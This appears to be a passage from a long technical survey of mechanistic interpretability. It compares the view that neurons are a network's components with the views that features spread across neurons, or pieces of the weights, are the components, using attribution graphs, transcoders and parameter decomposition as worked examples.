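The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the up value determines the sign. The neuron then multiplies its activation by its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation therefore also changes the residual stream, in the opposite direction to a positive one. A neuron's two signs, or poles, can respond to different things.

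In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles. This is reasonable, since later layers can respond differently to the two signs, but most readers wouldn't take "90% of neurons" to mean this.

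The figures also depend on several choices the auditor makes, as Cammarata explains in a note. The auditor has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count, since a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The auditor also has to decide whether to define "strong" by percentile or by a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and whether two similar idioms in different languages are one thing or two. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, and counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

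Cammarata says he would rather not have given a single score, but added one because early reviewers felt lost without it. His 90% and OpenAI's 1.7% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that neurons have become fifty times more readable. OpenAI measured whether an explanation could predict activations, while Cammarata's audit tests whether the things that activate a pole belong together, which is an easier standard to meet.

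### Measuring one model's neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is always on.

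To test how many neurons matter at once, they first kept the 320 strongest activations for each token among the 4,096 neurons of the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. Networks can be hard to read because many tiny influences can add up to a large one, a problem chips don't have. In this model, tiny influences mostly seem not to add up this way. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values.

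Tigges and colleagues then looked at what each neuron does in different contexts. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones it affected. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". This is a better criterion than whether the texts look alike to a person, because two very different texts may activate a neuron for the same reason. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

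Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each in plain language. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

| What a model had to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate strong activations token by token, to stand in for the switched-off neuron | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
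| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass. The description "Colorado" would distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one even if the neuron responded to all western states. Writing text that beats 10 billion tokens is more impressive, because a vague description would give the writer little guidance. The simulation is the most relevant to computation, because it tests whether the model uses the part of the neuron's behaviour that the description covers.

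These figures would be more informative alongside the same figures for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of many neurons that nobody thinks are components. If agents could describe random directions almost as well, the results would reflect the agents' skill or the regularity of language, and would not support treating neurons in particular as components. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes for this reason. Their headline results for descriptions cover only neurons, so those results alone are not enough to establish that neurons are the right units.

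### The replies

Cammarata's essay received much attention. *MIT Technology Review* reported that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while *Media Monitor* summarizes the views of its doubters. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

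Potts's complaint was fairer in October, before Tigges and colleagues published measurements. Other researchers have since tested or questioned those measurements.

The most detailed test of the sparsity result is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

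| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, in Gemma 3 from 37.9% to 21.5%, so Goodfire's claim that neurons are sparse holds in that sense. But the number of neurons needed rises, and anyone following a computation has to deal with all of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about eighty times as many neurons for one token as the 6502 has transistors. Part of the rise may come from the method, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of that loss stricter.

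The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept also looks small partly because they left out the shared expert. inneratom-ai calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

Mixtures of experts add a further complication, because a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on those tokens, and that they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The same may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check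 there. No study has yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure either.

Another reply is that a description that works on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, people want interpretability largely for situations nobody has anticipated. Goodfire can write text that activates a neuron more strongly than ordinary text does, which is some evidence that the descriptions extend beyond the data they came from. But Goodfire wrote that text to fit the description, and the worrying cases are those that nobody thought to describe.

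### Can a neuron be easy to describe and still be a poor unit?

In principle, a description can predict a neuron's activations closely and still leave out a difference that strongly affects later neurons. Suppose two neurons both respond to texts about Colorado. On one text their activations are 10.2 and 10.0, and on another they are 10.0 and 10.2. The description "Colorado" predicts both neurons' activations to within about 2%. If a later neuron gives the first a weight of 50 and the second a weight of −50, it receives +10 from the pair on one text and −10 on the other. This input depends entirely on the difference between the two activations, which neither neuron's description includes.

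The simulation test is some evidence that trained networks do not do this often, since a simulated neuron could not restore most of the repairable damage if the model relied mainly on such fine differences. But the test replaces one neuron while its neighbours keep their exact activations. Errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up over thousands, so a harder test would replace a large group of neurons with simulated ones at once. The hand-built curve detectors are still among the few cases where researchers have replaced the computation itself.

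Circuits made of neurons can also be small, which one would not expect if neurons were poor units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as learned features did in their experiments, and they used this result to trace circuits made of neurons. This is probably the best argument for the neuron view, because it concerns how neurons work together and does not depend on anyone's opinion of how a neuron is labelled.

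Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of its inputs had missed this. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

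Their results on facts give less support to treating single neurons as components. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still follow what was happening. But no single neuron held the fact, and a list of the neurons' descriptions would not explain how they produce it together.

The same limit appears when people use neurons for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which evidently use information that the chosen neurons lack. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours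 in altered models. They are useful despite the limit because they need no extra training.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can therefore both be roughly right. An engineer can describe every NAND gate in the 6502 without knowing that nine of them add two digits and a carry. Cammarata himself told *MIT Technology Review* that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

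Connections between neurons are harder to read in a transformer than in InceptionV1. In InceptionV1, the weights between the wheel neuron and the car neuron can be read directly, but a neuron in a transformer usually affects later ones through the residual stream. To find the strength of a direct connection, a researcher has to compare the earlier neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input weights. Because so many output vectors share the stream, almost every comparison gives a nonzero number, even between unrelated neurons.

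Linsefors (2026) argues for this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. (MLPs are a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons.) She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where interference between features would cause too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons while the connections between them remain hard to read.

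## The view that the components are features spread across neurons

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the network's components are features rather than neurons, and researchers have to find the features before they can trace any connections between them. Even if Cammarata is right that neurons match individual features more closely than the hypothesis implies, the same problem may remain in the residual stream.

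### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with only two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Feature that is on | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither number belongs to a single feature. The first rises for A and falls for B or C, so it looks polysemantic.

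A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −1/2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

| Features on | Readings for A, B and C | After a ReLU |
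|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the errors are negative and the ReLU removes them. When two are on, each is read at half strength. When all three are on, the readings are the same as when none are on, so no later layer could respond differently to the two cases.

Sharing works well if the features are rare. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together for about 3 inputs in 10,000. Giving A and B a number each and ignoring C would go wrong whenever C is on, which is 100 inputs in 10,000. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together for half of all inputs, and sharing would work far less well.

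A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, though. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and someone rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so a later layer can read both perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the directions overlap and whether the features are still readable, regardless of how many features each neuron responds to.

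### What small networks learned in 2022

The arrangement above would be a curiosity if training never produced it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does produce it, at least in very small networks. Their networks squeezed a list of invented features into fewer numbers and then tried to recover the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of features, W holds one direction per feature, Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back, and b is a bias. The team varied how often features were on, how much each one counted towards the error, and how many features and numbers there were.

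In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features with about five numbers. When the features were always on, the network kept the most important ones and left out the rest, which is the best that a network without the ReLU can do. As the features became rarer, it packed in more of them, at first as pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Small changes in rarity or importance could abruptly move a feature from being absent to sharing numbers with other features, or from sharing to having a number of its own. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 numbers, the features' directions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

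Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of anything beyond their toy model. The task was also easy, since the networks only had to copy features, most of which were independent of one another. The researchers knew the features in advance because they had invented them.

### Gates that no single neuron contains

A layer is comparable to a chip's memory because it stores features. The comparison extends to a chip's logic only if the network can also compute with features while they overlap.

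*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that can detect whether any two given inputs are both on. In the simplest version, each neuron connects to a random selection of inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Its total is the number of those inputs that are on, minus 1, so it is active only when at least two are on. To find out whether inputs 7 and 12 are both on, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both. Some of these neurons may be active because of another pair, but this hardly affects the average if few inputs are on at once.

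The network computes the AND of every pair this way. Each AND is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many ANDs, so an engineer searching the network neuron by neuron would not find any gates. Hänni and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons needed for all pairs of m features grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the inputs overlap. Shi and colleagues list a smaller figure for this result, roughly √m.

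Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit to this kind of sharing. They considered a network that can be made to compute any list of M ANDs by changing only its weights. There are so many possible lists that the weights must hold about M log M bits to specify one. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least about √(M log M). Storing which of M features are on can take as few as log M neurons, if few are on at once. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 neurons for storage and 4,500 for computation.

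This limit makes it more realistic to catalog a network's components. Nothing had previously ruled out the number of features growing exponentially with the number of neurons, which would have been too many to catalog. Under the limit, doubling the neurons in a layer allows only about four times as many computed features. But the limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list, so a network specialized for one regular list, such as all pairs, can exceed it.

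Small errors accumulate when a network computes over many layers, a problem that chips solve with clean signals. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that correct errors, which lets networks of width d imitate logic circuits of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit's design has a higher capacity, close to d², which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes to thresholding after each stage, much as a logic gate does.

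Designs like these show what weights could do, but it is less clear that training finds them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In 2025 it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the others, which looked like computation in superposition. A 2026 follow-up showed that the task had accidentally included some mixing between features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Another 2026 experiment removed the mixing and varied the error measure used in training. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each. Language models are trained with a different measure, so these results don't establish what happens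 in them.

### Connections that compute nothing

Overlap also makes weights misleading. Suppose a matrix M carries activations from one layer to the next. The effective weight from feature i to feature j is

effective weight = (direction of j) · (M × direction of i).

If the directions overlap, this number can be far from zero even when the network doesn't use the connection. In the three-feature example, for instance, the network only copies each feature, so M changes nothing and the effective weights are the dot products.

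| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Three of the nine weights do the copying. The other six exist only because three directions don't fit into two dimensions without overlapping. Someone who read this table as a wiring diagram would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two, and would look for a reason. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights. These weights affect the output when several features are on, but they make the network slightly worse or at best don't help it.

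The strength of a connection in a network doesn't reliably show whether it matters, since weak connections can matter and a strong one may be only interference. Olah and colleagues built a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and found that the real weights overlapped in size with the ones caused by interference, so no size cut-off could separate them. The same seems to be true of real models.

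They found ways to tell the real weights from the others in principle. One is to remove a weight and see whether the network gets worse. Another is to train a second toy network from a different random start, since the real weights tend to be similar in both networks and the others tend to differ. But a set of 30 million features, the size Anthropic has used for one model, has about 900 trillion ordered pairs, far too many to test one by one.

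An approach that takes less computation is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a feature that makes a model more likely to name a game. Many of the feature's strongest raw connections led to features with no clear relation to games, and after the correction many more of the top connections made sense. However, the correction discards connections through which one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are seldom active at the same time.

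Another way to avoid interference is to study one input at a time. A feature that is off sends nothing along its connections, whatever their weights, so only the connections between active features matter. Olah and colleagues write that they developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference.

### From activations to an attribution graph

The features have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a second network trained on the first. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, in which few entries are nonzero, and then tries to rebuild h:

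z = σ(Uh + b), rebuilt h = Dz + c.

U and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are biases, and σ is ReLU or a similar function. Each column of D is a direction that might be a feature. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activations and activity in z. The second penalty leads training to pick out features. In the three-feature example, z could represent the activations (−0.5, 0.87) with two active entries, one for each number, or with one active entry for B. Training favours using B because it is sparser.

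Researchers usually call the entries of z "features", but these need not be the features the network uses. An autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only about 12 million were ever active. Tests of an autoencoder's quality can also be too easy to pass. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

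A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not what the layer does with them. A transcoder describes that computation by learning to produce the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using many units, few of which are active at once. Each unit has an input direction and an output direction, so the direct connection between two units is again a dot product.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons. This shortens the graphs. For an analogy about capitals, transcoders trained on single layers produced a chain of seven features that all meant Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer.

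Replacing all the neurons with such a transcoder gives a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. That is impressive for such a drastic substitution, and still far too inaccurate for studying a particular answer. The team therefore builds a corrected version for each prompt:

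1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They substitute the transcoder and add an error term for each layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there.
3. They fix the attention heads' proportions, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at their recorded values. Apart from each feature's own threshold, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain.
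4. They draw an edge between each pair of active features, with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight between them. The edges into a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total before the threshold.
5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The result is an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar roles.

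The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, but only because the error terms force it to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that one input. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model and must be tested with experiments on that model.

### Austin and 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They prompted the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The model might have memorized this answer from similar sentences, or it might have identified the state first.

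In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the route through Texas.

The team then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

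In a graph of Haiku adding 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that the model uses parallel paths. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Others estimate the answer's size, with a feature for sums near 92. Together they give 95. The 6502's adder uses a chain of carries, but nothing in this account of Haiku corresponds to a carry.

The path for last digits includes features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and there is a mathematical reason for an intermediate step like this. A unit's total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

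total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4).

A unit's input adds a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. For the same reason, no single neuron can compute the sum digit of two binary digits.

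Suppressing the features for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept its estimate of the sum's size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. They also mislabelled several features when they had only ordinary text to go by. They noticed the mistakes because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100, but most subjects don't allow such a complete check.

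Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The method has since spread beyond Anthropic, which released software for applying it to open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Features that split

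A chip has a fixed number of transistors, while the number of features in a model depends partly on how large a dictionary the researchers choose to train. In a larger dictionary, a general feature tends to split into several specialized ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had narrower features.

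The sparsity penalty is one cause of this. Suppose a network represents a green square with one feature for green and another for square. A dictionary with separate entries for green and square needs two active entries, while one with an entry for green squares needs only one. The penalty therefore favours the combined entry, even though the network represents the two properties separately. In a related problem, called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover. For example, a feature for US cities might no longer respond to New York and Los Angeles. Barez and colleagues add that the features can differ between training runs that start from different random numbers.

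Grouping related features by hand partly solves the problem, but the groups then depend on the researcher. Matryoshka autoencoders are a more principled fix. They train nested dictionaries together, so that a small set of general features has to work without the specialized ones. Shi and colleagues report that in one model this cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 for features representing the first letter of a word, while reducing accuracy in rebuilding the activations by two percentage points. In a test on board games, where researchers knew the right features, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other kinds. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found less splitting when they divided up the weights instead of the activations.

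### Attention and silent features

Attribution graphs take the attention heads' proportions as given. They show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", and the model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains little, because the interesting part is how a head found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer to a feature that marked option B as correct, without showing how the model determined that the date was right. The team found many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

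One recent response is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads drew on fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attention effects between features then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. The explanations are shorter, but they describe the altered model. Another difficulty is that a single head may be the wrong unit. When Bushnaq and colleagues split the attention weights of a small language model into pieces with recognizable roles, the pieces typically spanned several heads.

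The graphs also omit features that are off. On a chip, a 0 on a wire carries as much information as a 1, so an engineer would never leave the 0s out. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress the features that make it decline to answer. Explaining why Haiku makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing why the declining features were off, but the graph doesn't show them. The team could include these features once it suspected they were involved, for example by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. Without that suspicion, someone would have to choose from tens of millions of features that are off.

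### A substitute of a different form

Perhaps the most basic objection is that a transcoder is a separate model from the network it approximates. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that because it computes in a different form, its features are hard to relate to the original network's weights and nonlinear functions. The transcoder could match the original on ordinary text and behave quite differently on other inputs.

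Ameisen and colleagues accept this. They write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function. They also show how unusual text can cause problems, using a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused the request, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause.

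Their main reply is to test the graphs on the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually switching the first one off, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because the team usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest, and the way they intervene guarantees agreement in the layers before that point. A changed answer, such as "Sacramento", is better evidence because the method does not guarantee it.

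Newer transcoders leave less of the computation to error terms. Researchers measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a design that lets layers share a budget of active features. The design scored higher than three alternatives, though it beat a version with a fixed budget for each layer by only 0.04. A higher score means less of the computation is unexplained, but it doesn't show that the explained part works as it does in the original model.

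Neurons are an obvious alternative because they can be used without a substitute. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found more mixed results. With 10 to 100 units active, one published family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons, but another type did not, and many transcoder features were close to single neurons. Using a different form has drawbacks, and it now seems less certain that it always brings a benefit.

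That drawback is easiest to see when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who has found the 6502's overflow circuit can point to the transistors that set the flag. The graph for Austin identifies Texas features in a transcoder, but someone who wanted to edit what the model knows about Texas would still have to find which of the model's own weights to change.

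## The view that the weights must be split into components

Since 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey have pursued the idea that a network's components are pieces of its weights, first at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire. They argue that activations show what a network represents, while the weights and the nonlinear functions do the computing. On this view, anyone who found the component for Texas would also know which weights to change.

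*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect that some pattern of weights, spread across the whole network, holds this fact and nothing else. Subtracting the pattern should change the output only when the network is using the fact, and not, for example, when it generates text about tax law.

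Proponents of this view accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of the network would be perfectly accurate. They object that it would be needlessly long and that many of its parts would be polysemantic.

The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its weights on any one input. This is plausible, because the weights leading out of a ReLU neuron have no effect when the neuron is off, and weights that respond to one direction in the activations do nothing when the activations are orthogonal to it. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if every input used all the weights equally, there would be no separate parts to find.

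### Splitting a 2-by-2 matrix

The weights from one layer to the next form a matrix, W. Parameter decomposition writes it as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix made from a direction it reads, V, and a direction it writes, U. Given an input x, the term outputs U multiplied by the dot product of V and x. The example below has two terms, the first with V = (1, 1) and U = (1.5, 1.5), and the second with V = (1, −1) and U = (0.5, −0.5).

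| | W | Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Bottom row | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose the network receives only multiples of two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1). For (1, 1), W outputs (3, 3). Piece 1 produces all of that, and piece 2 outputs zero. For (1, −1), W outputs (1, −1), all of it from piece 2. Each input needs only one piece, and removing the other doesn't change the output. All four original weights contribute to both outputs, so none of them is specific to one input.

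There are many other ways to write W as a sum, and most are useless. If we split W by columns, for example, the left column contributes (2, 1) to the output for the input (1, 1) and the right column contributes (1, 2), so computing that output takes both pieces.

A subtler bad split can seem to find specialized components that don't exist. Suppose the input (1, 1) occurs in texts about cats and in texts about dogs. Someone could make two copies of piece 1, label one "cats" and the other "dogs", and add a negative copy so that everything still sums to W. Keeping only the "cats" copy gives the right output on texts about cats, so it looks like a specialized component. But removing only the negative copy leaves both positive copies, and the output is (6, 6), twice what it should be. A good test therefore has to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces in different combinations, not just all at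 once.

A matrix can also have more useful pieces than it has rows. The network that stored three features in two numbers used a matrix with two rows and three columns, one column per feature. The right way to split that matrix is by column, because an input with only feature A on multiplies the other two columns by zero. Braun and colleagues applied their method to a toy network of this kind and recovered one component for each feature.

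### The four requirements

The pieces are found by training, as in any network, so the requirements have to be written as penalties that training can reduce. The version Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four requirements.

| Requirement | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | Whatever the pieces miss goes into a leftover piece, and a penalty on its squared size keeps it small |
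| The model needs few pieces on any input | A penalty on each piece's importance score, added up over all pieces |
| The model can do without the other pieces, in any combination | A penalty on how much the model's predictions change when those pieces are partly or wholly removed |
| Each piece is simple | Every piece is rank-one, and a further penalty falls on pieces that the model needs often |

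The importance score, g, runs from 0 for a piece that the model can do without to 1 for one that it needs in full. A second network predicts g for every piece at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by

g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with a score of 0 can end up anywhere from absent to fully present, and the predictions should be the same regardless. The leftover piece always has a score of 0, so the model must not depend on it.

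This also settles how to treat two pieces that cancel each other out. VPD counts both as needed, because removing only one changes the model's output, even though removing both does not.

The penalty on frequent use is meant to separate mechanisms that the rank-one requirement can leave combined. Two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different occasions can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the other penalties don't favor splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. They therefore penalize one piece that is needed half the time slightly more than two that are each needed a quarter of the time. They aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and say that the field has no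 general one.

To predict the scores for a language model with four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues used a network with eight layers, each more than two and a half times as wide as the language model's. The pieces are simple, but a researcher relies on this large, unexplained network to identify which of them matter on a given text.

### From attributions to an adversary

The first version, by Braun and colleagues, was too computationally demanding for anything beyond toy networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. The method estimated which components mattered using gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change and can poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely. The researchers also had to specify in advance how many components an input would need on average, and the method worked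 only if that guess was close.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) fixed all three problems. They switched to rank-one pieces within single matrices, which take far less memory. They trained the importance scores instead of computing them from gradients, and no longer had to guess how many pieces an input would need. They also tested the scores by removing random amounts of the pieces scored as unneeded. This version worked on toy networks that the first version could not handle.

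Random removal was too weak a test for language models. With r drawn at random, about half of each unneeded piece remains on average. If thousands of pieces each have a small effect that the scores missed, some will push the prediction one way and some the other, and the errors will largely cancel. VPD adds an adversary, a procedure that follows gradients to find the values of r that do the most damage. It can remove the pieces that push one way and keep those that push the other. Decompositions trained without the adversary did much worse under this kind of attack, though they looked fine under random removal.

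### A four-layer language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into pieces, allowing up to 38,912, and training used about 10,000. The model needs 205 of those 10,000 for an average token, or about 2%.

Removing only the leftover and keeping all of those pieces raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with a score above zero raises it to 2.94, which matches the original model after 12% of its training. That is a large drop in ability, though this test replaces all 24 matrices at once.

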